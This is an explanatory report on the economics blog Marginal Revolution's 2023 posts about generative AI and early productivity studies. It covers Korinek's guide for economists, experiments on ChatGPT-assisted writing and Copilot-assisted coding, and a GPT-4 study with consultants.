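# Marginal Revolution on generative AI in economics research and early productivity studies, 2023

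## Marginal Revolution and its 2023 posts on AI at work

Marginal Revolution is an economics blog that Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, both professors at George Mason University, have written since August 2003. Between February and July 2023 it published five short posts on how generative AI, which produces new text, code, images or other content on request, affects intellectual work. Four introduced other people's research: a guide to language models for economists, an experiment with programmers, another with people who write for a living, and a study of customer-support agents. The other announced a paper by Cowen and Tabarrok. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI familiar to the public, only in November 2022, and few researchers had yet measured whether such tools helped people work.

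Cowen holds a chair in economics at George Mason and is chairman of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at the university. In 2023 he also wrote a column for Bloomberg and hosted a podcast, *Conversations with Tyler*. Tabarrok, whose research ranges from law and economics to voting theory, also holds a chair at Mercatus. They wrote the introductory textbook *Modern Principles of Economics* and founded an online teaching site together, so they had a practical reason to care what students could do with a chatbot.

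Cowen also founded and runs Emergent Ventures, a fellowship and grant programme at Mercatus for people whose ideas could spread widely. By August 2023 it had made awards to more than 400 people. The programme supported one of the AI studies, the writing experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the blog disclosed this when it covered the published version.

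### An abstract and a line of comment

In *Celebrating Marginal Revolution's 20th Anniversary*, an August 2023 episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, Cowen said the blog had published four to five posts a day for most of its history. The blog is free to read. Its posts include essays, restaurant reviews and, nearly every day, a numbered list of links with a few words on each. A large share of the posts consist of an abstract or an excerpt from someone else's work with a line or two of comment.

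One such post went up in February 2023, directly after the one on the economists' guide. It consisted only of the abstract of a paper by Jonathan Gruber and two colleagues, on Finnish payments to mothers who stay at home with small children, and two sentences of comment. The sentence above the abstract was a warning that the results came from Finland and might not hold elsewhere. The one below was a prediction that they would annoy some social conservatives and some supporters of generous maternity leave. Cowen said on the podcast that his habit was to "assume the reader knows everything and give them nothing", and that many readers relied on the comment section to work out what he meant.

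### Why a blog mattered to working papers

Economists usually circulate a study as a working paper before peer review, and they often revise it before publication. Two of the best-known series come from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) in the United States and the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR) in London. CEPR warns on its papers that they often represent "preliminary or incomplete work" and that anyone who cites them should allow for this.

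Anyone who wanted evidence on generative AI at work in the spring of 2023 had to look among working papers, and it helped to have someone pick out the interesting ones. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of customer support, came out as an NBER working paper in April 2023 and was published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reached a journal much sooner. The draft was dated 10 March and labelled as not peer reviewed, and the finished article appeared in *Science* on 14 July. Even four months was a long time for this technology, since OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after the date on the draft.

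Tabarrok recalled on the podcast that academics looked down on blogging at first, but that after about five years prominent economists began sending their papers to Marginal Revolution and asking for a post. By 2023 most of the rival economics blogs from that period were gone.

In *The Impact of Economic Blogs*, an older study, World Bank economists David McKenzie and Berk Özler measured how blog links affect views of economics papers. They collected 94 papers that six economics blogs had linked to, and matched the date of each link to monthly counts from RePEc, an online index of economics papers. Their regression compared each paper with itself over time, so that a famous paper's usual popularity would not be mistaken for an effect of the blog. It also included the month before each post, to check whether bloggers were merely picking papers that were already gaining attention. They found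 no sign of a rise in views that month.

On average, a link from Marginal Revolution brought a paper about 300 extra abstract views in the month of the post. Blattman, a development economist whose own blog was one of the six studied, relayed that an average NBER paper drew 10.3 abstract views a month through RePEc between the third and fourteenth months after its release. At that rate, 300 views would take about 29 months. McKenzie and Özler later published the full study in a journal as *Quantifying Some of the Impacts of Economics Blogs* (2014). Their data come from before 2012, a time when economists had more blogs to read and argued less on Twitter, so 300 is only a rough guide to 2023.

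Their other estimate, that only 1 to 2 percent of the readers of the more popular blogs clicked through to the abstract, probably matters more for the AI posts. If the rate was similar in 2023, nearly everyone who learned of these studies from Marginal Revolution knew only what was in the post, which was the authors' own summary and whatever the blog added.

### Language models in early 2023

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. In Marginal Revolution's *Teaching and Learning Economics with the AIs* (2023), Tabarrok gave the example that "Banner" is the likely next word after "the Star-Spangled". In training, the program predicts each next word in the text, compares its prediction with the actual word, and slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right word more probable. To answer a question,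 the trained model adds a likely next word (strictly, a fragment of one) to the text of the question, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers usually train a chatbot further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that the likely continuation of a question is a helpful reply.

Tabarrok warned against thinking of a language model as a chatty way to search the internet. The training text shaped the model's parameters but is not stored in a database, so the model can compose sentences that nobody has written before. It can also produce fluent falsehoods, because nothing in the basic process looks up the answer. ChatGPT could not search the web at the time, and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could, still made mistakes. In February the blog quoted the technology analyst Ben Thompson on a widely shared exchange in which Bing Chat kept stating that the year was 2022.

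The models changed quickly over these months. GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020, was the established model, and the first ChatGPT ran on a closely related one. In February the blog reproduced a passage by the researcher David Rozado describing a GPT-3 model that shared "a very recent common ancestor" with ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In January Marginal Revolution reported that Claude, a competing model from Anthropic, had earned a marginal pass on a blind-graded law and economics exam at George Mason.

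In April, Marginal Revolution recommended a forthcoming book by Peter Lee, Carey Goldberg and Isaac Kohane, who had tried GPT-4 before its release. The blog quoted their finding that GPT-4 correctly answered more than 90 percent of the questions from the US medical licensing exam. An economics exam and a medical one are not comparable, but a result obtained with the first ChatGPT could not be assumed to hold for GPT-4, let alone for the models of 2026, without a fresh test.

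### The five posts

The order of entries in the blog's monthly archives fixes the first four dates to within a day or so.

- 13 or 14 February 2023: *Language Models and Cognitive Automation for Economic Research*, on a guide by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, to using language models in research.
- On or just before 14 March: *The Impact of AI on Productivity*, on an experiment with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests computer code. The blog's post on GPT-4 followed almost at once.
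- 17 or 18 March: *Teaching and Learning Economics with the AIs*, on Cowen and Tabarrok's own paper about GPT models in economics education.
- On or just before 25 April: *Generative AI at Work*, on the study of customer-support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond.
- July: *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs*, on the writing experiment with ChatGPT, by then in *Science*.

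Marginal Revolution covered both papers within days of their submission. Korinek (2023) submitted the guide *Language Models and Cognitive Automation for Economic Research* to CEPR on 11 February, and the blog had posted the NBER version by 14 February, six days before CEPR published its own. Brynjolfsson and colleagues submitted their paper to a public preprint server on 23 April, and the blog covered it within about two days.

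Only the March post on the teaching paper, of the five, identifies its writer. It contains the words "Tyler and I", so it is Tabarrok's. Ben Casnocha, a long-time reader who took part in the anniversary podcast, said he could tell the two men apart by their headlines, since Tabarrok capitalises the words and Cowen does not. This rule of thumb is little help when a post reuses the paper's title, as the posts on Korinek and on the customer-support study do.

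### Passing on, recommending, judging

Marginal Revolution's posts treated the studies in different ways. The April post gave only the abstract and the authors' names, while the blog recommended Korinek's guide as worth reading. The Copilot post is the clearest example of the blog judging the evidence, because it objected to how far the researchers had stretched their result. The July post expressed pleasure at the grant programme's part in the work and a wish for a similar study with GPT-4, but gave no verdict on the findings. Tabarrok's post announced his own paper, so its approval is hardly independent.

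A post without comment indicates some interest in a paper, but not necessarily agreement with it. Cowen said on Conversations with Tyler that he covers only a small fraction of what he reads, so his choice of a paper carries some information. He also recalled that the blog was among the first to report on Bitcoin. He did not understand it even superficially at the time, but covered it because it was a new idea and he regarded the blog as a forum for new ideas. In the same week as the post on the customer-support study, the daily links included a note that reproducing an email on the blog did not amount to endorsing it. The note concerned emails, not research papers, but it supports the same distinction between posting something and agreeing with it.

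Tabarrok and Cowen were enthusiastic about AI, but I don't think this shows that they accepted every favourable study. In March 2023, in a Marginal Revolution post about the accounting firm PwC giving 4,000 of its legal staff access to an AI tool, Tabarrok predicted that all white-collar work would be transformed within a year. But in the Copilot post, from the same week, the blog complained about an extrapolation.

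### Productivity and the kinds of evidence

Productivity is output per unit of input, which in these studies usually means tasks finished, or customer issues resolved, per hour of work. Time saved and productivity gained are different percentages that are easily confused. A writer who finishes a report in 30 minutes instead of 60 has cut the time by 50 percent but raised output per hour by 100 percent. This calculation assumes that the faster report is as good as the slower one, so a careful study has to measure quality as well as time.

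Economists care about output per hour because its growth allows incomes to rise over the long run. In February 2023 Marginal Revolution published remarks that one of its authors had made at a forum on how science is organised. He dated a slowdown in Western productivity to 1973 and said it was probably ending, citing ChatGPT and mRNA vaccines among his reasons. A study of a few hundred writers or programmers cannot settle such a broad claim, but it can test the first step in the argument, that an AI tool helps the people who use it.

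The research in the five posts addresses that question with three kinds of evidence. In a demonstration, such as Korinek's guide, someone gives a model a range of tasks and reports the results, which shows what the model can do but not how much time it saves a typical user. In a controlled experiment, such as the writing and coding studies, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a tool, so they can attribute later differences between the groups to the tool. In an observational study of a deployed system, such as the one at the customer-support centre, researchers follow employees doing their real jobs while the firm introduces the tool. Because these workers were not randomly assigned, the researchers must find a fair comparison among them.

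## Demonstrations of what language models can do for economists

Korinek wrote the February 2023 guide for economists who were curious about what they could use language models for. It describes 25 uses in six areas, shows a prompt and the model's answer for most of them, and rates each use from 1 to 3. Uses rated 3 are highly useful, meaning the model works as expected most of the time and will save the researcher time. Those rated 2 are useful but somewhat inconsistent, so the researcher has to check the output carefully. Those rated 1 are experimental, with inconsistent results that need significant human oversight.

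| Area | Highly useful (3) | Useful (2) | Experimental (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Brainstorming; counterarguments | Evaluating ideas | |
| Writing | Drafting from notes; editing; evaluating text; titles; tweets | | |
| Background research | Summarising; formatting references; translating | Explaining concepts | Searching the literature |
| Coding | Translating code between languages | Writing, explaining and debugging code | |
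| Data analysis | Pulling data out of text; changing the format of data | Sorting text into categories; judging its tone; standing in for human subjects | |
| Mathematical derivations | | Writing down a model | Solving its equations; explaining a given model |

Thirteen uses scored 3, nine scored 2 and three scored 1. The ratings are Korinek's impressions as of 1 February 2023, and he called them subjective. He ran the tests on a GPT-3 model that he considered slightly more powerful than ChatGPT, and he set it to give the same answer each time so that others could reproduce the results. The model could not access the internet, and a prompt and its answer together could not exceed about 3,000 words.

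Korinek thought language models were most useful for what he called micro tasks, which come up many times a day but are too small to hand to a human assistant. An economist writing a paper would not ask an assistant to work out one step of algebra, because the answer would take too long to arrive. A model produces an answer within seconds, so it can be worth using even if it is sometimes wrong. Korinek had got used to working with software that regularly made basic logical errors with great confidence, though he admitted that he would not hire a person who did the same.

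Marginal Revolution posted the paper's abstract, called the paper "very good" and recommended it, but did not discuss any of the uses or ratings.

### One success and one failure

In one of the successful examples, Korinek gave the model three sentences about students' grades, including one about Sally, who got an A- in both economics and maths. He asked for one line per student, with the name and the two grades. The model returned three correct lines, with Sally's grade entered twice. An economist could type three lines just as quickly, but a program can send such an instruction for thousands of documents, for example to pull stock prices out of news articles.

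The failure came on an undergraduate-level problem. A consumer with income m buys two goods, x at price p and y at price 1. The consumer's satisfaction, or utility, is x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ) + y, where ρ governs how quickly extra units of x come to add less utility. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on x adds as much utility as a dollar spent on y. The extra utility from a little more x is the derivative of the first term, x^(−ρ), so the condition is x^(−ρ) = p.

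The model set up the problem correctly except for a reversed sign that did not carry over into the next lines. It then got the derivative wrong by keeping the divisor, writing x^(−ρ)/(1−ρ). If ρ is 2 and the price is 4, the faulty condition has no solution, because x^(−2) would have to equal −4. Korinek called the rest of the derivation "largely gibberish".

Korinek then corrected the bad line and had the model continue. It reached the right answer, x = (1/p)^(1/ρ), with the remaining income going to y. With the same numbers and an income of 10, the consumer buys half a unit of x for 2 and spends 8 on y. But when he also fixed the reversed sign, which should have helped, the model produced gibberish again. He tried several other derivations and found too many mistakes for the model to be useful.

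The model also made errors in plain explanations. It swapped the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics and repeated the swap when Korinek objected. A student who needed the explanation would have had trouble noticing the mistake. The first theorem holds that a competitive equilibrium is efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. The second holds, roughly, that a competitive market can reach any efficient outcome if the starting distribution of resources is right.

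### Where the 10–20 percent comes from

The table of grades shows why a demonstration cannot measure time saved. One correct answer does not show how often the model fails on other texts, how long an economist spends writing prompts and checking the output, or how long the job would have taken without the model.

Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) wrote in *Machines of mind*, a Brookings Institution article, that Korinek had estimated from the 25 uses that economists could be 10–20 percent more productive. The February paper does not contain this estimate. It predicts only that economists who use the models will become "significantly more productive", and it reports no timings.

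Korinek's March 2023 slides, *Large Language Models and Cognitive Automation*, listed "early estimates of 10%, 20%, 50% productivity gains" for cognitive workers in general, but gave no source. Since Korinek co-wrote the Brookings article, its 10–20 percent figure is presumably his own judgement and not somebody else's misreading. It may well be a sensible guess from an experienced user, but the article put it in the same sentence as Noy and Zhang's experimental result, which makes it look firmer than it is.

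Baily and colleagues opened the article with a more dramatic claim, that one of them had used ChatGPT to do a week's worth of research in a morning. One such morning every five to nine weeks would raise a researcher's average output by 10–20 percent, even if the tool gave no help the rest of the time.

### Cowen and Tabarrok on how to ask

Korinek noticed that small changes to a prompt, even in spacing or punctuation, could completely change the answer. Most of Cowen and Tabarrok's *How to Learn and Teach Economics with Large Language Models, Including GPT* (2023) is advice on how to write good prompts. *ChatGPT (and other large language models) for teaching and learning* (2023), a post on an economics teacher's blog, Sex, Drugs and Economics, listed nine tips from the paper, including adding plenty of detail and specific keywords, asking for comparisons and lists, and continuing to ask questions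 on the same topic.

Cowen's favourite tip was to ask for an answer in an expert's voice. In Marginal Revolution's *What is the single best way of improving your GPT prompts?* (2023), he suggested asking how Milton Friedman might explain the causes of inflation, instead of just asking what the causes are. A language model continues a text in a likely way, and text that mentions Friedman is probably better informed than the average remark about inflation. The paper's list of suitable economists includes Cowen and Alex Tabarrok. Users who do not know any experts can ask the model to name some.

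Cowen supported the tip with a story about a friend who asked GPT-4 about the Norwegian author Jon Fosse and got a wrong answer, then asked for a Fosse expert's answer and got a very good one. A single retry is weak evidence, because a chatbot's answers vary between attempts. Korinek gave a better example, a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. When he asked the model to state its intermediate steps, it correctly answered that the ball costs 5 cents. Without that request, it frequently answered 10 cents, the mistake that people tend to make. Each step the model writes out becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one.

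Cowen and Tabarrok also wanted to correct a common idea that a GPT is a front end to the internet. They asked ChatGPT how the cartoon character Fred Flintstone was like Hamlet, a question they could not find answered anywhere online. ChatGPT suggested that both struggle with their sense of purpose, Hamlet over avenging his father and Flintstone over providing for his family.

In the Marginal Revolution post on the paper, Tabarrok also disputed the idea that a GPT is just autocomplete. He replied that autocomplete mostly makes statistical guesses from earlier queries, while a GPT acts as if it understood what words mean. For example, it can use the fact that a car can be fast and red but not fast and slow at once. He thought GPTs were probably building internal models that help them predict the next word. His "as if" limits the claim to how the program behaves and leaves open whether it understands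 anything.

Like Cowen and Tabarrok, Korinek wrote that language models form an internal model of the world during training, and recommended them as both assistants and tutors. The two papers seem to differ on mathematics. As Sex, Drugs and Economics reported, Cowen and Tabarrok showed ChatGPT solving calculus problems step by step. It also worked out the market outcome under perfect competition, monopoly and Cournot competition, in which a few firms each decide how much to produce. The teacher had thought this was still some time away, and began to reconsider the weekly assignments in a first-year course. Both findings could be accurate, since a standard textbook problem is probably easier for a model than an unusual one, and the examples in a demonstration are chosen.

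The advice on prompts became outdated sooner than the argument about autocomplete. Korinek (2023), in *Generative AI for Economic Research*, the journal version of the guide, judged that the importance of prompt engineering "may have been somewhat overstated", because newer models were better at working out what a user wanted. He still advised users to supply context, as they would for a bright intern on the first day. In March, Cowen had wondered whether humanity would divide into people willing to add "silly bits" to their prompts and people unwilling to. That division now looks less likely, at least for the reason he gave.

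### Language models as experimental subjects

One of Korinek's 25 uses was to simulate people. He described five invented voters to the model and asked whether each would support looser immigration rules for educated workers. The answers were plausible, but he had no real voters to compare them with, and he warned that such simulations might repeat false stereotypes.

John Horton, an economist at MIT, had explored the idea in more depth by running experiments on GPT-3. Economic theorists often work out what a perfectly rational person, *Homo economicus*, would do. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) proposed using a language model, or *Homo silicus*, in a similar way. The researcher gives the model preferences and information, places it in a situation and records what it chooses. Because the model has learned from a huge amount of human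 writing about shopping, bargaining and work, its choices may resemble people's. Horton's paper, which now has two co-authors, acknowledges funding from Cowen and the Mercatus Center, among others.

One of the experiments borrows a question from a 1986 study by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, in which a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82 percent of the human respondents called this unfair or very unfair. In the February 2026 revision of the paper, Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 six political outlooks, from socialist to libertarian, and four price rises, and collected 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations. Left-leaning simulated respondents objected more, and larger rises generally drew more objections.

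In about half of the combinations, however, all 100 answers were the same. Real conservatives or socialists would be unlikely to agree so completely, so the method looks better suited to finding the direction of an effect than to measuring the spread of opinion. The model may also have memorised the 1986 study. Horton and colleagues tested this by translating the question into ten languages and rewording it with other goods, and they report that the effects persisted.

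They recommend simulations mainly as a cheap way to try out an experiment before running it on people, and accept that the results still need to be confirmed by real human behaviour. They also disclose a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software they use. They have moved the GPT-3 results to an appendix because they consider those models "woefully out-of-date".

### Invented citations and borrowed ideas

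Literature search was the only use outside mathematics that Korinek rated experimental. When he asked the model for references to less-cited works in February 2023, it "blatantly made up articles". Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval measured the problem the same year by having GPT-3.5 write about every category in the subject classification that economics journals use. Korinek reported that more than 30 percent of the citations it produced did not exist. GPT-4 did better, but it got the publication details wrong for one of Korinek's own papers, which had been cited close to 200 times.

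Korinek's explanation was that a model keeps an abstract representation of its training text and loses some of the detail. That is usually good enough for explaining inflation, but a reference has to be exact. He recommended tools that look papers up, such as Elicit, a search engine for academic work, and found that models formatted references well once a person had supplied the correct details. In *Large Language Models learn to collaborate and reason* (2025), he wrote that by the end of 2024 search with language models was "becoming increasingly reliable for research". The 30 percent figure describes a 2023 model working from memory, so it is a poor guide to a system that searches first.

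Another objection, which better search does not address, is that researchers who delegate their writing may get worse at thinking. Korinek had presented drafting from bullet points as a way to concentrate on ideas. This treats having an idea and writing it down as separate jobs, but many people find the gaps in an argument only when they try to write it out. In the journal version, he raised a similar worry that researchers who ask models for ideas might rely less on their own critical thinking, and that their work might become more alike if they all consulted the same one or two models.

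Korinek expected researchers to be as careful about accepting each suggestion as they are with colleagues, but he thought subtle harms might still build up over time. He believed humans were still better at judging content, even where models were better at producing it. That is a reason to leave the final decision to the researcher, but judgement needs practice, and a demonstration lasting a few minutes cannot show how that judgement changes over several years.

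### The journal version and its machine referee

The *Journal of Economic Literature* published the revised guide in December 2023, with most of the examples redone on GPT-4. Among the uses in both versions, Korinek changed only two ratings. He raised explaining models from experimental to useful and lowered counterarguments from highly useful to useful. Yet in March he had found GPT-4 significantly better on the research tasks where the older model had fallen short. A three-step scale is too coarse to show much of that improvement, and his standards may have risen as the models improved.

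The models were still weak at mathematics. GPT-4 set up a consumer's problem and took the derivatives correctly, but dropped a term when it divided one equation by another. When Korinek pointed this out, it restored the term but made a new mistake on the next line. A version of ChatGPT that could run code produced a correct simulation of the Solow model, a standard account of how saving and population growth shape an economy. But it then wrote that total capital was approaching a steady level, which cannot happen with a growing population, and its chart showed capital still rising.

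Korinek also gave the February paper to Claude 2, an Anthropic model that could read about 75,000 words at once, and asked for a referee report. His *Online Appendix* reproduces the report, which recommended publication after minor revisions. It suggested stating when the experiments took place and which model he had used, although the paper already stated both and the report's own summary mentioned GPT-3. More usefully, it noted that the ratings were subjective and that a survey of researchers who had used the models might make the ratings more robust.

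Claude 2's feedback tended to be upbeat, so Korinek then asked whether the paper would suit the *American Economic Review*, one of the field's most selective journals. The answer was no, partly because the paper did not rigorously evaluate the effect on research or productivity. This criticism is fair and applies equally to the 10–20 percent figure. Korinek noted that some of the comments resembled those of the journal's actual referees, and he expected models to revolutionise refereeing. But he found them poor at producing insightful comments on more analytic or quantitative papers.

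Marginal Revolution returned to the guide in April 2024 with *Generative AI for economists*, this time commenting on the profession as well as the paper. The post stated that research methods were changing and that "most of the profession is asleep on this one".

### From chatbots to agents

Korinek had promised the journal's editor regular updates, and the journal's page for the article lists three, from June 2024, December 2024 and August 2025. The second, *LLMs Learn to Collaborate and Reason* (2024), covered reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. In effect, these models do by default the step-by-step reasoning that Korinek had to request in the bat-and-ball problem. In an interview quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2025), he said that reasoning models had become very powerful at formal maths since about autumn 2024, and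 that he now used AI at essentially every stage of research, including deriving economic models. Deriving models was one of the three uses he had rated experimental in 2023.

The third update, Korinek's *AI Agents for Economic Research* (2025), is an entirely new paper. An AI agent combines a language model with planning, memory and tools, so it can carry out a task in many steps without a new prompt for each one. In a Deep Research system, for instance, one agent divides a question into parts, other agents investigate the parts at the same time, and the first agent combines their findings into a report with citations. Korinek wrote that these systems could cut the time for a literature review from weeks to less than an hour, although they sometimes missed the most important papers, especially in less established fields. He produced many of the paper's examples by describing what he wanted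 in ordinary English to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Agents also made mistakes harder to catch. A user can see a chatbot's mistake in its answer, but an agent may build several further steps on a mistake before anyone looks. Korinek warned that such errors could reach the final output unnoticed, and that invented citations and statistics still occurred. He also found in August 2025 that agents struggled with economic reasoning at a researcher's level. He advised treating agents as a professor treats a team of research assistants, by planning the work, supervising it and checking the results in detail.

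By 2026 economists were demonstrating agents on whole pieces of research work, not just micro tasks. Marginal Revolution's *Using agents to build economic datasets* (2026) presented Deep Research on a Loop, a method that sends agents to gather the same information for each unit in a set, such as every country in every year. Researchers first fix the variables, coding rules and standards for acceptable sources, which the agents then apply to every unit, recording any gaps or uncertainty. In a trial on tax expenditures, the revenue that governments give up through tax breaks, the agents covered eight Latin American and Caribbean countries and returned 129 sources and 136 evidence records. These counts measure how much the agents collected. Estimating how much labour the method saves would also require comparing its accuracy, its cost and the time people spend checking with those of a dataset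 built by hand.

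## Controlled experiments on writing with ChatGPT and coding with Copilot

Korinek's demonstrations did not show how long each task would have taken without a language model. Noy and Zhang measured this for short writing tasks by having half of the participants in their experiment work without ChatGPT. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About 40 percent were managers, and the rest were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts and human resources staff.

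Each person did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email, each meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 more for good work. After the first task, Noy and Zhang told a randomly chosen half to sign up for ChatGPT, showed them how it worked and let them use it on the second task. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for something. Three experienced people from the same occupation then graded each text from 1 to 7, without knowing which writers had ChatGPT.

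The graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.44 between two grades for the same text, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Any one grade is therefore unreliable, but the disagreement should not favour either group.

### Faster work and higher grades

In their March working paper, Noy and Zhang reported that ChatGPT reduced the time taken by 0.8 standard deviations and raised quality by 0.4 standard deviations among 444 participants. A standard deviation measures how widely results are spread. It was roughly 14 minutes for the time spent on the first task, so 0.8 standard deviations is about 11 minutes.

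The version in *Science*, with 453 participants, reported that access to ChatGPT cut time by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent. On the second task, people without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average and got a grade of 3.8, while those with access took about 11 minutes less and got 4.5.

The 40 percent reduction in time per task raises output per hour by 67 percent, since 1/(1 − 0.40) = 1.67. A writer whose time per task fell from 27 minutes to 16.2 would finish 3.7 tasks an hour instead of 2.2, not counting the improvement in quality.

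The effect of actually using ChatGPT was probably even larger, because a fifth of those with access chose not to use it on the second task and between 10 and 20 percent of the comparison group used it anyway. ChatGPT also saved time when participants could earn an extra $3 for a grade of 6 or 7, so they were not simply rushing because good work earned them too little. Noy and Zhang made a fifth of the participants spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, to see whether ChatGPT improved the text when it could not save time. Grades in that group rose by 0.33 standard deviations, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

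### Weak writers and strong writers

ChatGPT also narrowed the gap between weak and strong writers. The correlation between participants' grades on the first and second tasks was 0.41 in the group without ChatGPT, but only 0.14 in the group with it. In the ChatGPT group, participants with low first grades improved them by one or two points, while those with high first grades maintained theirs. Both saved about ten minutes.

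Most people seem to have handed in what ChatGPT wrote. A third of those with access said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Those who edited were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text, and those who edited longer did not get higher grades. Noy and Zhang also had the graders mark some raw ChatGPT answers, and people who used ChatGPT did no better on average than ChatGPT alone. The gap shrank largely because the same program was writing for everyone, so the result is not evidence that weak writers had improved.

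Two weeks after the experiment, 34 percent of the people who had been offered ChatGPT had used it in their real jobs in the past week, compared with 18 percent of the others. After two months, the shares were 42 and 27 percent. Introducing people to ChatGPT once had a lasting effect on whether they used it, but these figures measure reported use, not productivity on the job. Users rated ChatGPT's usefulness at work at 3.66 out of 5 in the first follow-up, down from 4.4 in the experiment. About a third of the people who were not using it said it wasn't useful to them, mostly because it lacked knowledge of their customers and products.

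That complaint reflects the main limits of the experiment. The tasks were short and self-contained, so a participant could paste the instructions into ChatGPT and get a usable answer. Real assignments are often vaguer and depend on things that only people in the company know. Nobody checked the texts for factual accuracy either. Noy and Zhang thought that requiring it would make the tasks feel artificial or take too much of the graders' time.

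This is a serious gap for a tool that was known to invent facts. A press release could get a high grade for style even if it contained a made-up figure. If a careful writer needed 11 minutes to check ChatGPT's text, the time saving would be gone. Noy acknowledged in MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* that people would have to spend time checking facts and writing prompts, but he still expected some gain in speed.

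### The July post and the grant

Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract in July and added two sentences, presumably by Cowen, since the post was written on behalf of Emergent Ventures, which he runs. He wrote that the experiments dated from "a bit earlier" and that he was "keen to see something similar attempted with GPT-4". The participants had used GPT-3.5, and the experiment ended on 21 February, three weeks before GPT-4 came out.

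The other sentence expressed pleasure that Emergent Ventures had been able to support the work. Noy and Zhang acknowledged the grant in both versions of the paper, along with money from MIT's economics department and the US National Science Foundation. The grant is a reason not to treat the post as an independent recommendation, because a paper in *Science* reflected well on Cowen's programme. It is weak evidence against the results, because Noy and Zhang registered their plans before collecting the data, the graders did not know who had used ChatGPT, and anyone can download the data and code. The grant also does not show that Cowen agreed with their conclusions, since funders normally commit money before they know what a study will find.

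The coding experiment that the blog had covered in March involved a more direct commercial interest. Three of the study's four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

### One web server and two percent of GDP

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 programmers through the freelance marketplace Upwork in May and June 2022 and randomly assigned 45 of them to use Copilot. Everyone had to write a simple HTTP server in JavaScript that reads a request for a file and returns either the file or an error message. The clock stopped when the program passed 12 automatic tests. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

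Thirty-five people in each group finished. They averaged 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 56 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 21 to 89 percent. Copilot very probably helped with this task, but the experiment was too small to show whether it saved a fifth of the time or most of it. Peng and colleagues did not examine code quality beyond the tests.

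Marginal Revolution quoted these results and complained that the authors "extrapolate wildly", but concluded, "Still, worth thinking about." In the passage it criticized, Peng and colleagues noted that 4.6 million Americans worked in computer and mathematical occupations in 2021 and earned $464.8 billion, or roughly 2 percent of GDP. They wrote that the effect on GDP growth would be notable if the result applied to all of these workers.

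"Wildly" is a little harsh, because Peng and colleagues made their claim conditional, gave no figure for GDP, and warned that the benefits might vary between tasks and programming languages. They also understated the effect by mistakenly calling 55.8 percent the increase in productivity, when it is the reduction in time. Going from 161 minutes to 71 means 126 percent more servers per hour.

Neither percentage applies to a whole occupation, though. A simple server is new code with a clear specification, and a model could learn from the many examples on the internet. Programmers also have to understand old code, find faults, review colleagues' work and agree on what to build. Suppose tasks like the server take up 8 hours of a 40-hour week and Copilot doesn't help with the other 32. A 56 percent saving on 8 hours is about 4.5 hours, so the week's work takes 35.5 hours and output per hour rises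 by about 13 percent. The true figure depends on how much the tool helps with each kind of task and how much time each kind takes, and Peng and colleagues measured only one kind. Their occupational group also included statisticians and data scientists.

### The GPT-4 test that Cowen wanted

Researchers had already run an experiment of the kind requested in the July post when it appeared. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4 in May and June 2023 with 758 management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. One group worked without AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 plus a short training in writing prompts.

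About half of the consultants, 385 people, developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks and worked 25.1 percent faster. Graders scored their answers between 5.7 and 5.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.4 for the consultants without AI. As in the writing experiment, people who had done worse on a preliminary task gained most, but those in the top half gained as well.

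The other 373 consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had tested the task beforehand to make sure GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone just pasted in the material.

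Of the consultants without AI, 84.5 percent recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6 percent of those with GPT-4 and 60 percent of those with GPT-4 and the training. Together, the two AI groups were right 19 percentage points less often than the group without AI. They also finished sooner, and graders who did not know the right answer found their recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong. This casts some doubt on the quality scores in Noy and Zhang's experiment, where the graders also judged texts without checking the facts.

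The 19 points come from a single task that the researchers designed to defeat the model, so they don't measure how often consultants run into such tasks. Ethan Mollick, a co-author, explained in his newsletter One Useful Thing that the team had trouble finding a task where skilled people would reliably beat GPT-4. Newer models might well get the brand question right, but their wrong answers on other tasks could still convince people.

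### Programmers in their own jobs

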